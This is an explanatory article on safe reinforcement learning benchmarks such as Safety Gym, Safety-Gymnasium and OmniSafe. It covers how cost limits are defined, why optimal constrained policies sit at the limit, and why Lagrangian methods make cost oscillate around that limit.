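# How close safe reinforcement learning agents stay to their limits in Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe results

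## The benchmarks, the cost limit and three ways of being close to it

In safe reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns a task by trial and error and must keep some measure of harm under a set limit. Researchers compare algorithms largely on simulated robots, and two common sets of tests are Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Safety-Gymnasium, its 2023 successor from Peking University. OmniSafe, from the same university, is a library of algorithms to run on such tasks. In published results, trained agents often finish close to the limit rather than well below it, and what "close" means depends on how the benchmarks define harm.

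### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

At each time step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation (for a robot, sensor readings), picks an action (motor commands) and gets a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In these benchmarks the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, or the average of that sum over many episodes.

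It is hard to build safety into a single reward because nobody can check before training which penalty will produce which level of safety, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the paper behind Safety Gym. Too small a penalty gives an unsafe agent, and too large a one may give an agent that learns nothing. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, the car earns the most by driving recklessly. The designer can instead fix the acceptable collision rate and adjust the fine during training until the car meets it.

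Hence the second signal. Alongside the reward, the environment emits a cost at each step, and the designer puts a ceiling on its total. Researchers call the resulting problem a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at step t, T is the end of the episode, and d is the cost limit. E is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce, so the constraint applies to an average. A policy with a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half exactly meets a limit of 25.

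The formula also treats every cost under d alike. Policies with average episode costs of 3 and 24 are both admissible, and only their returns distinguish them. Ray and his co-authors intended this because, in their view, a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, marked by d, below which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer.

Many authors define the constraint with a discount factor, which shrinks costs that come later in the episode, but usually report plain sums. This difference matters when comparing papers. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) do this in *CRAX*, a faster benchmark modeled partly on Safety-Gymnasium. Their formal problem limits the discounted cost, a formulation they call the most widely adopted in the field, and they report the undiscounted episode cost as an estimate of the discounted one.

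### Robots, tasks and things to avoid

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one actuator for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, which it has to coordinate to turn or go straight. Doggo is a quadruped with three controls in each leg, and it must first learn to walk.

Each robot can face three tasks. In Goal, it drives to a marked circle, and a new circle then appears elsewhere. In Button, it presses the highlighted button among several, and in Push, it pushes a box into a goal circle. The robot receives a reward at each step. In Goal, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation, this is the reduction in distance to the goal since the previous step, times a constant, plus a bonus on arrival. Since new goals keep appearing until the episode ends, a faster robot collects more bonuses.

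In the way stand several kinds of unsafe elements:

- Hazards are circles on the ground that charge cost while the robot is inside them. They offer no physical resistance, so nothing stops a robot from driving straight across one.
- Vases are light, fragile blocks that the robot should not touch or move.
- Pillars are rigid obstacles that do not move.
- Gremlins are objects that move about, and the robot has to stay out of their path.

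In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. The robot detects objects with a lidar-like sensor, which divides its surroundings into 16 sectors and registers how near objects of each kind are, up to 3 units away.

Each task has three difficulty levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. In the Goal task, level 1 scatters eight hazards and one vase over a square 3 units on a side, and hitting the vase adds no cost. Level 2 scatters ten hazards and ten vases over a square 4 units on a side, and hitting a vase does add cost. Combining three robots, three tasks and levels 1 and 2 gives 18 constrained environments.

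Every episode begins with a new random layout, which Ray and his co-authors chose to keep agents from memorizing a route. The same policy will therefore meet a clear path in one episode and a cluster of hazards in the next, so its episode cost varies even after training is over.

### What Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe added

Safety Gym connected to the MuJoCo physics simulator through a software bridge that lost support after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the environments directly on MuJoCo and added two robots (Racecar and Ant), tasks such as running in a circle between walls, camera-only versions, and settings with several agents.

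Their most consequential addition for the study of limits is the set of velocity tasks. Six simulated bodies, among them Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, earn reward for moving forward quickly. At each step the environment computes the body's speed, for a body moving in a plane

$$v = \sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2}$$

and charges a cost of 1 if v exceeds a speed limit. There are no obstacles and no random layouts to speak of, which makes these tasks much more predictable than the navigation tasks.

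To set the speed limits, the developers trained each body with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that optimizes only reward, and took half the highest speed the body reached once training had converged. This deliberately puts reward and cost in conflict, because an agent trained only for reward is known to exceed the limit by a wide margin. The limits do not mark the speed at which a body would fall over or break something.

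One version of Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation lists the PPO training as one million steps, and another lists it as ten million. The speed limits also changed between releases. Humanoid's fell from 2.3475 to 1.4149, while Hopper's roughly doubled, from 0.37315 to 0.7402. Two papers that report a cost for the same velocity task may therefore have used different speed limits.

Speed-limited robots had appeared before 2023 in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which introduced the algorithm FOCOPS. One experiment in that paper set the cost limit differently, at 25%, 50% or 75% of the cost that an unconstrained PPO agent incurred.

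Along with the environments, Ji and his co-authors released SafePO, a library of 16 safe reinforcement learning algorithms, and published results for them. OmniSafe is a broader software framework that covers agents that learn from fresh experience, from stored data and from a learned model of the environment. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024, *OmniSafe*) built it because OpenAI's starter code, which had four algorithms, had not been maintained since its release. An "OmniSafe result" is the performance of OmniSafe's code on tasks that come from elsewhere, so OmniSafe is not strictly a benchmark like the other two.

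### Twenty-five steps in a thousand

All 18 constrained environments in Safety Gym use an indicator cost, which is 1 at any step where an unsafe interaction occurs and 0 otherwise. The number and severity of interactions in a step do not change the cost, so a robot that touches a vase while standing in a hazard still receives a cost of 1.

With such a cost, the episode cost is simply a count of unsafe steps. Ray and his co-authors ran episodes of 1,000 steps and set d to 25. The arithmetic is short:

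$$\frac{25}{1000} = 0.025$$

An agent may spend 2.5% of its time in violation, on average, and still pass.

The cost limit of 25 is a convention that doesn't follow from the robots or the hazards. The Safety Gym paper leaves the limit to the human designer and doesn't include it in the definition of the environments. Ji and colleagues used 25 for the SafePO results, and in 2026 Tomilin and colleagues still called a policy safe when its episode cost stayed below 25.

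The reduction in unsafe steps needed to meet the cost limit of 25 varies widely between tasks. In the SafePO results, unconstrained PPO had an average episode cost of 48.2 with the Point robot in the level 1 Goal task, so an agent there has to nearly halve its unsafe steps. In the HalfCheetah velocity task, PPO's average cost was 933, which means that it broke the speed limit on more than nine steps in ten, and an agent has to reduce its unsafe steps by a factor of 37.

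Some papers don't use the conventional limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets it at 0 to train agents that almost never incur cost. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses 10 for its Safety-Gymnasium tasks. An average cost of 18 can be well within one paper's limit but over another's, so a reported cost means little without the limit d.

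### How the 2019 protocol scores an agent

Ray and his co-authors proposed three measurements: average return, which is the task score; average episode cost, which the constraint limits; and the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the total number of steps. They included the cost rate because mistakes during training would also do harm if the robot were real. With 1,000-step episodes, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average cost per episode over training was within the limit of 25.

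"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" ranks every agent that fails the constraint below every agent that satisfies it. With a cost limit of 25, an agent with an average episode cost of 25.1 and a high return therefore ranks below one with a cost of 24.9 and a very low return. Among agents that satisfy the constraint, one beats another if it does better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other.

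For averages over many environments they converted cost into a normalized violation,

$$\bar{M}_c = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\; J_c^{E} - d)}$$

where J_c is the agent's average episode cost, J_c^E is that of unconstrained PPO in the same environment, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The score is 0 for any agent at or under the limit, whether its cost is 24.9 or 2. (At this aggregate level they relaxed the strict rule slightly and accepted a violation "within noise of zero".) A lower cost can still earn credit, but only through the cost rate, which covers the whole of training and not the final policy alone.

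### The algorithm families

PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimization) ignore cost. Most safe algorithms start from one of these and add a way to keep cost within the limit d. The grouping below largely follows OmniSafe's *Supported Algorithms* documentation.

| Family | Examples | How it handles the cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual | PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian | Updates the policy and a Lagrange multiplier in turn; the multiplier is a weight on cost that rises when cost is above d and falls when it is below |
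| PID-controlled primal-dual | CPPO-PID, TRPO-PID | Sets the same weight with a feedback controller from engineering |
| Trust-region | CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS, CUP | Looks for the best small policy change that should satisfy the constraint |
| Penalty | IPO, P3O | Replaces the constraint with a penalty term in the objective |
| Switching | CRPO | Improves reward when estimated cost is within d, and reduces cost otherwise |
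| Augmented state | Sauté | Adds the unspent part of the cost limit to the agent's observations |
| Early termination | PPO-EarlyTerminated | Ends the episode once its cost passes the limit |

### Three meanings of "close to the limit"

An agent's average episode cost may lie near d when training ends. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), for example, PPO-Lagrangian had a limit of 20 on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks and finished with average costs between 18.50 and 20.78. Two of the six averages were above 20, by less than one unsafe step per episode, and the strict 2019 rule would rank both agents below any agent that stayed within the limit. An agent with a cost near the limit could still be bad at its task. In Push and Button, returns fell to near zero for every method.

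Cost may also swing above and below d over the course of training. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes severe oscillation in the reward and cost curves of primal-dual methods, especially as the policy nears the boundary between satisfying and violating the constraint. Ji et al. saw the same pattern in SafePO, where PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training both far above and far below the limit than the trust-region method CPO did. A run whose cost alternates between 5 and 45 averages 25 over training, even though its cost is never near 25, and its final figure depends on when training stops.

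A robot can also be physically close to a violation, such as when it passes a few centimeters outside a hazard or moves just under the speed limit. This margin is a distance or a speed, not an amount of cost. An indicator cost is 0 on every such step, however small the margin, so none of the three 2019 measurements reflects this kind of closeness.

An average episode cost near the cost limit does not show that an agent stays physically close to the edges of hazards or to the speed limit. A Point robot that drives through the middle of one hazard in every episode, takes 25 steps to cross it, and keeps well clear of all the others has an average episode cost of exactly 25. A robot that follows the edge of every hazard on its route without entering any has a cost of 0, which is as far below the limit as an agent can get. Similarly, in the velocity tasks, an agent that spends 25 steps at twice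 the speed limit and 975 at half of it has a cost of 25, while one that spends 1,000 steps at 99% of the speed limit has a cost of 0. Distinguishing these agents requires step-by-step positions or speeds, which an average episode cost does not contain.

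## Why the best policy uses up the cost limit

In most of these tasks, a perfect solution to the constrained problem would have an average episode cost just under d, so an agent that ends training there did not necessarily struggle to meet the limit.

A policy with an average cost of 15 under a limit of 25 can be improved if a riskier policy has a higher return at an average cost of 55. Using the riskier policy with a 10% probability in each episode raises the average return, and the average cost rises only to 19, which is still within the limit. The same method improves any policy that leaves part of the limit unused, unless that policy already has the highest return possible without a limit.

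### The optimality conditions

Write J_r(π) for a policy's average return and J_c(π) for its average episode cost. The Lagrangian, a standard device for constrained problems, combines them in one formula:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight on cost. For any fixed λ, maximizing L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the agent receives r − λc at each step. A policy π* and a multiplier λ* solve the constrained problem if they meet four conditions:

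$$\pi^* \text{ maximizes } L(\pi, \lambda^*), \qquad J_c(\pi^*) \le d, \qquad \lambda^* \ge 0, \qquad \lambda^*\big(J_c(\pi^*) - d\big) = 0$$

Mathematicians call the last condition complementary slackness. Since the product is zero, at least one of its factors must be zero. Either λ* is zero, in which case cost carries no weight and the agent simply maximizes reward, or the average episode cost equals d. So when λ* is positive, the best policy uses the whole limit. The constraint is then binding, which means that loosening it would raise the return.

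The proof that these conditions are enough fits on one line. For any policy π that respects the limit,

$$J_r(\pi) \;\le\; L(\pi, \lambda^*) \;\le\; L(\pi^*, \lambda^*) \;=\; J_r(\pi^*)$$

The first step holds because J_c(π) − d is zero or negative, the second because π* maximizes L, and the third because of complementary slackness.

A suitable λ* also has to exist. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same optimal value under Slater's condition, which requires some policy to stay strictly below the limit. In the Goal task, a policy that keeps the robot parked outside every hazard meets this condition. The guarantee covers standard constrained problems. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) deals with agents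 that must respect the limit when the environment's dynamics are uncertain, and it does not rely on this guarantee.

These results are about the best possible policy, which a neural network may not be able to represent. A weaker result still holds for networks. Suppose training has settled on a network whose average cost is below d, and no small, permitted change can improve it. Small enough changes keep the cost below d, so the limit permits all of them. Training on reward alone would therefore also have stalled at this network.

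### The multiplier as a price

Economists interpret the multiplier as a shadow price, the rate at which the best achievable value improves as the constraint loosens. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this by minimizing x² subject to x ≥ 1. The minimum is 1, at x = 1, where the multiplier is 2. Relaxing the constraint to x ≥ 0.9 should therefore lower the minimum by about 0.2, and the actual drop is 0.19, to 0.81.

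In Safety Gym, the price is the extra return the best policy could earn per extra unit of allowed cost:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{increase in best return}}{\text{increase in } d} \quad \text{(for a small increase in } d\text{)}$$

Since the best policy maximizes r − λ*c, λ* also determines which violations are worthwhile. At λ* = 0.24, a shortcut that takes 10 unsafe steps through a hazard is worthwhile only if it adds more than 2.4 to the return. The best policy therefore uses its allowed unsafe steps on the violations that add the most return per unsafe step.

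The proof in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* relies on the best achievable return being a concave function of the cost limit, so each further unit of allowed cost adds no more return than the one before. The added return falls to zero once the limit reaches the cost of the best unconstrained policy.

The size of λ* depends on the units of reward. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that multiplying every reward by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies λ* by the same constant. A λ of 2 in one task and 0.2 in another therefore doesn't mean that the safety constraint is ten times as restrictive in the first.

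### A linear program over state-action frequencies

The best policy may have to randomize, so the die in the opening argument was more than a trick for the proof. This is easy to see in the mathematician Eitan Altman's treatment of constrained Markov decision processes, which describes a policy by how often it takes each action instead of by its rules.

Let q(s, a) be the average number of times per episode that the robot is in state s and takes action a. (In an episode of fixed length, the state includes the step number.) Return and cost are then weighted sums of these frequencies:

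$$J_r = \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad J_c = \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\, c(s,a)$$

The frequencies also have to balance, since a robot can only act in a state as often as it arrives there. This requirement is also linear in q, so the whole problem is a linear program, which maximizes one weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within bounds. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) gives the version for episodes of fixed length and notes that the usual method of working backward from the last step no longer finds the best policy. Dividing q(s, a) in the solution by the total frequency of state s gives the policy's probability of taking action a in that state.

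With finitely many states and actions, the possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A linear program has an optimal solution at a corner, so without a cost limit some deterministic policy is best. The limit cuts through the solid and creates new corners where it crosses an edge. Each new corner represents a mixture of two policies, one under the limit and one over it. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) gives a linear program that computes such mixtures directly.

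Very little randomness is necessary. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves that, in sensor scheduling, the mixture needs at most one more deterministic policy than there are binding constraints, so a single cost limit requires at most two. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that, for long-run averages, an agent with one constraint needs to randomize in at most one state. The agent can also avoid randomizing by rotating through actions in a fixed order.

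The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses a two-state example to show how much an agent can gain by randomizing. The agent receives a reward and a second signal, whose average must not fall below zero. Only the first step counts. In the right-hand state, the agent scores +1 on both. In the left-hand state, where it starts three times in four, it can stay and score zero on both, or move right for a reward of +1 and a second signal of −1. If it always moves, the second signal averages −0.5, which is below the limit. If it never moves, it stays within the limit but its average reward is only 0.25. If it moves with a probability of one third, the second signal averages exactly zero, which is the limit, and the average reward is 0.5, twice what it gets by never moving.

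### A worked example: 40% direct, 60% cautious

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot has two policies, a cautious one that goes around the hazards and a direct one that drives through them. For simplicity, assume every episode under a given policy turns out the same.

| Policy | Return | Episode cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 15 | 5 |
| Direct | 27 | 55 |
| Best mixture for d = 25 | 19.8 on average | 25 on average |

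If the robot uses the direct policy in a fraction p of its episodes, its average cost is 5 + 50p. Setting this to 25 gives p = 0.4, and the average return is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 27 = 19.8. Moving from the cautious policy to the direct one adds 12 to the return and 50 to the cost, so the price is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{27 - 15}{55 - 5} = 0.24$$

Raising the cost limit d from 25 to 26 would increase the best return from 19.8 to 20.04. Once d reached 55, the robot could drive directly every time, so raising the limit further would not increase the return.

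The average cost is exactly 25, although no single episode has that cost. Forty percent of episodes have a cost of 55, more than twice the limit, but the policy still satisfies the constraint, which applies only to the average.

Knowing the right value of λ is not enough to find this mixture. At λ = 0.24, return minus λ times cost is 13.8 for both the cautious policy and the direct one, so every mixture of them also scores 13.8, including the ones that break the limit. The direct policy scores higher at 0.23, where the cost is 55, and the cautious policy scores higher at 0.25, where the cost is 5. Any algorithm that adjusts λ during training has to cope with that jump in cost.

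*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) studies the same difficulty in a monitoring task. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in the region between them. Choosing with equal probability between the two moves available in each state solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the rewards guarantees that an agent will learn to do so. The proposed method keeps updating the multipliers while the trained agent is running, so that the agent switches between behaviors and meets the requirements over time.

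Benchmark robots have more options than the one in the example. Layouts vary from episode to episode, so a policy could drive directly in the layouts where this gains the most and cautiously in the rest, without rolling a die. It could also mix risky and careful moves within each episode, which might bring the cost of most episodes nearer to 25. The linear program contains only averages, so these arrangements are equivalent in it if their frequencies q are the same.

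*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises a practical objection to randomizing, which is that random decisions would be hard to account for or explain in an application such as autonomous driving. A different constraint can remove the need to randomize. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) requires the policy to respect the limit from every situation it can reach, and proves that every policy in a mixture must then be admissible by itself, so a deterministic policy can be optimal. In the invented example, this rule would leave only the cautious policy, so the return would fall from 19.8 to 15 and 20 of the 25 units of allowed cost would go unused.

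### When part of the limit goes unused

Under the original constraint on the average, an agent can still finish well below d for several reasons.

If the task is easy to do safely, the policy with the highest return may already have a cost below d, in which case λ* is zero and the limit has no effect. Ray and colleagues ran PPO and TRPO without constraints partly to rule this out, and found that these agents got their high returns by taking unsafe actions.

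An agent may also be too poorly trained to gain reward by taking risks. A Doggo that hasn't learned to walk toward a goal gains nothing by crossing a hazard. In the 2019 results, plain PPO learned to walk, but PPO-Lagrangian's average return over the six constrained Doggo environments was 0.0 on a scale where PPO's was 1. OpenAI acknowledged that the hardest environments might be beyond the techniques of the time. But poor performance doesn't guarantee a low cost. PPO-Lagrangian's normalized violation on Doggo was slightly above zero, so at least some of those runs ended over the limit.

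An agent may also stay below the limit because its algorithm is conservative. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* compares PPO-Lagrangian, which observes the true cost, with RLSF, which has to infer it from feedback. On the Goal task, with a limit of 20, RLSF finished with an average cost of 8.20 and a return of 5.78, while PPO-Lagrangian finished with a cost of 20.70 and a return of 23.50. RLSF had both the lower cost and the lower return on all six tasks. This is what we would expect if staying below the limit gives up reward, although RLSF may also have learned the tasks less well for other reasons.

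Reaching the limit doesn't prove that a policy is optimal. A robot can take 25 unsafe steps without getting any closer to its goal. Tomilin and colleagues note that in their own benchmark, more refined strategies can raise the return while the agent stays within the limit.

### Is 25 safe enough?

This argument takes the limit d as given, and a policy that uses up the limit is only as safe as the limit itself. Ray and colleagues preferred constraints to multi-objective reinforcement learning because they had in mind a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes the system "meaningfully or usefully safer". Multi-objective agents trade several goals off against one another, with no standard way to mark such a point. On this view, an agent that goes further below the limit gives up return for no useful gain in safety.

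For some harms this is plausible. Stooke and colleagues give wear and tear on a robot's parts as an example of something to limit. If a workshop replaces a joint every year regardless of its condition, there is little point in driving gently enough to make it last three. Established engineering fields also use limits of this kind. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) describes how nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers analyze hazards, weigh the severity and frequency of possible incidents, and set requirements that must hold before they consider a risk controlled.

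The Safety Gym paper introduces the cost limit of 25 among its experimental settings without giving a reason, and so does Achiam's thesis, which includes the same experiments. This lack of a stated reason is the basis for the objection that 25 was a convenient number and never marked a saturation point.

The evidence mostly supports the objection. Ray and colleagues used a cost limit of 25 for all 18 environments, although a unit of cost can mean standing in a painted circle in one and touching a fragile vase in another. The point where harm saturates would presumably differ between the two. Nothing in the simulator changes at the 25th unsafe step, which has the same cost as the first. A year later Stooke and colleagues, including Achiam, who also co-wrote the earlier paper, kept 25 for the Point robot's level 1 Goal task but used 50 for Doggo's level 2 Goal task and up to 200 for Doggo's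 level 1 Button task. A limit of 200 would be a strange choice if safety saturated at 25.

Later researchers openly choose limits for other reasons. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* explains that limits typically vary with task difficulty, so that they are neither too loose nor too tight for an informative comparison. Tomilin and colleagues adjust the limit to make their tasks harder or easier.

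Two claims in the 2019 paper are hard to reconcile with giving no credit for reducing cost below 25. Ray and colleagues defend the cost rate by arguing that equal sums of cost typically mean equal risk. If so, reducing cost from 24 to 3 removes as much risk as reducing it from 46 to 25. They also say in the introduction that robots working with people should never injure them while exploring, which implies a limit of zero for that kind of harm.

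One practical reason to allow some cost is that the original Goal environment for the Point robot was not designed for zero-cost tasks. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) notes this and uses a different setting with eight hazards, each 0.3 meters in radius. Some papers set the limit to zero anyway, including *SB-TRPO* and, for the Push tasks, *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023). Because cost is never negative, an average of zero requires zero cost in essentially every episode, so a robot can no longer offset bad episodes with good ones. No policy can have a cost below zero, so a zero limit also violates Slater's condition, and the 2019 duality theorem no longer guarantees a finite Lagrange multiplier.

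The objection refutes the idea that an average cost of 24.9 is safe enough, but it is a much weaker argument against using 25 as a common pass mark. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats 25 as Safety-Gymnasium's native limit, checks which methods meet it and only then compares their rewards. That procedure tests whether an algorithm can hold cost to a requested level, and almost any level that puts reward and cost in conflict would do. Achiam similarly argues in his thesis that Safety Gym is useful for judging whether a learning procedure is well designed, but that its hazards are too crude for judging whether a system is safe to deploy.

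## Why the Lagrange multiplier makes cost oscillate and overshoot

PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the multiplier λ after each batch of episodes to hold cost at the limit. The adjustment lags behind the cost, so cost tends to swing around the limit before it settles, and it may not settle.

### One training iteration

OmniSafe's implementation goes through four steps in each iteration:

1. The current policy plays a batch of episodes. The example configuration in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* documentation uses batches of 20,000 steps. That makes 20 episodes of 1,000 steps per batch, and 500 iterations in a training run of ten million steps.
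2. The program averages the episode costs in the batch to estimate J_c.
3. It updates the multiplier by the rule below, where α is a learning rate.
4. It updates the policy on the same batch, using the new λ to weigh cost against reward.

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

The policy update works with advantages. The reward advantage A_r of an action is how much more reward it led to than the policy's average from the same state, and A_c is the same quantity for cost. PPO-Lagrangian makes actions more likely if they score well on

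$$\frac{A_r - \lambda A_c}{1 + \lambda}$$

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the update steady as λ grows. Reward and cost have equal weight at λ = 1, and cost has 90% of the weight at λ = 9. PPO also discourages large policy changes in a single iteration, so the policy moves only part of the way toward the best one for the new λ.

The libraries modify the plain multiplier rule used in most of the theory. According to SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* documentation, λ starts at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035 and is updated by the Adam optimizer, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient. If the first batch has an average cost of 50 under a limit of 25, the plain rule would raise λ by 0.035 × 25 = 0.875, but Adam would raise it by only about 0.035.

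### The multiplier as a running total

Applying the rule K times, and ignoring the floor at zero, gives

$$\lambda_K = \lambda_0 + \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big(J_c^{(k)} - d\big)$$

λ is a running total of how far cost has been above or below the limit. Control engineers call this integral control. The total keeps growing while cost is above the limit, even if cost is falling quickly, so it peaks when cost gets back to the limit. By then λ is larger than needed to hold cost there, and cost keeps falling. λ comes down only as iterations below the limit cancel out the earlier ones above it. Once λ is low enough for the agent to take more risks, cost rises, but λ keeps falling until cost is back at the limit.

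*Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports that policies violate the constraint while the multiplier λ is too small and become too cautious once it has grown too large. The first overshoot happens when λ starts near zero, because the agent then trains almost like plain PPO and its cost can rise far above the limit before λ has built up. OmniSafe lists overshoot among the method's known problems and warns that a large starting value or learning rate for λ may give low reward, while a small one may lead to violations.

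λ cannot fall below zero, which limits its swing on one side. Once it reaches zero, it stays there during further iterations with cost below the limit, so a long safe period does not delay the response to the next violation.

### A toy simulation

Two invented formulas are enough to reproduce the cycle. The first stands in for the policy update and the second is the multiplier rule with α = 0.01 and d = 25:

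$$\text{new cost} = \text{cost} + 10\,(1 - \lambda)$$

$$\text{new } \lambda = \lambda + 0.01\,(\text{new cost} - 25)$$

Cost rises when λ is below 1, because the agent gains more from reward than it loses from the penalty. Cost falls when λ is above 1 and stays constant when λ equals 1. The simulation starts at a cost of 35 and λ = 0.8.

| Iteration | Average episode cost | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0 | 0.80 |
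| 2 | 37.8 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 32.8 | 1.36 |
| 7 | 25.3 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 14.7 | 1.19 |
| 12 | 12.2 | 0.94 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 0.64 |
| 17 | 25.1 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 35.5 | 0.82 |

Cost peaks at iteration 2 and λ peaks at iteration 7, a quarter of a cycle later. The cycle takes about 20 iterations and never dies out, so the cost is 37.8 again at iteration 22. The average cost over iterations 0 to 19 is 25.1, very close to the limit, but 11 of those 20 policies exceed it. A run that stops at iteration 12 produces a cautious agent with a cost of 12.2, while one that stops at iteration 22 produces an agent well over the limit.

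The order of the updates affects the size of the swings. In OmniSafe's documentation, the multiplier update comes after the policy update, but the code updates λ first, as the toy model does. If the policy update used the old λ and the multiplier update used the old cost, the swing would grow by a factor of about 2.6 every 20 iterations.

### The oscillator equation

Platt and Barr found the mathematics of this cycle in 1988, while studying how neural systems could solve constrained problems. Stooke and colleagues restate their result. Let x be the policy's parameters, f the quantity to minimize (here, the negative of the return) and g the amount by which cost exceeds the limit. If training runs continuously instead of in steps, the updates are

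$$\dot{x} = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \dot{\lambda} = \alpha\, g(x)$$

where a dot means the rate of change over training time. Differentiating the first equation brings in the rate of change of λ, and the second equation says that this is αg. The result no longer contains the rate of change of λ:

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\, \nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g$$

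This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The middle term is the friction and the last term is the spring. The spring term accelerates the parameters back toward the point where cost equals the limit, and they overshoot because they are still moving when they reach it.

The learning rate α and how sharply cost responds to the parameters together set the stiffness of the spring, and so the frequency. Without friction, quadrupling α doubles the frequency. In the toy model, raising α from 0.01 to 0.04 shortens the cycle from about 20 iterations to about 10.

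Damping comes from A, which measures curvature, or how the slopes of return and cost change as the policy changes. Platt and Barr proved that if A is positive definite, meaning there is damping in every direction, the system converges to a solution that satisfies the constraint, though cost can still oscillate on the way. The toy model has no curvature because an extra unit of cost always adds the same return, so its oscillation never fades. Suppose instead that the gains from risk diminish, so that each unit of cost above 25 lowers the next change in cost by 0.1 and each unit below raises it by 0.1. The oscillation then shrinks to about a third of its size every 20 iterations.

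Constrained Markov decision processes are prone to this lack of friction. In Altman's linear program, return and cost are both weighted sums of the state-action frequencies, so neither has any curvature. Those frequencies depend nonlinearly on a neural network's parameters, which may add friction in some directions and remove it in others. The equation also assumes exact gradients, whereas PPO-Lagrangian takes finite steps using noisy estimates. The equation therefore explains why oscillation is likely, but the size of the swings in Safety Gym has to be measured experimentally.

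### What happened in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues used the plain multiplier as the baseline for their own method, which adds terms to damp the swings. With it, cost oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the Safety Gym environments. In the level 1 Button task with the Doggo robot and a cost limit of 200, cost and λ oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. The toy model has the same lag, which Stooke and colleagues recognized as typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

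They then varied the multiplier's learning rate over a wide range in Doggo's level 2 Goal task, with a limit of 50. As the learning rate rose, the swings in cost became shorter and smaller and then disappeared, but returns fell. The toy model shows why the swings shrink. If cost starts at the limit and λ starts 0.2 too low, cost peaks at 31.4 when α is 0.01 but only at 28.2 when α is 0.04, because λ makes up the shortfall sooner.

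To find out why returns fell, Stooke and colleagues examined the multiplier in the Button task. At a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times their moderate setting, the share of the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), kept jumping between extremes. When nearly all the weight is on cost, the agent learns almost nothing about its task in that iteration. Noise probably makes the jumps worse, because each cost estimate comes from a limited number of episodes with random layouts, and at a high learning rate a few unlucky layouts change λ a lot.

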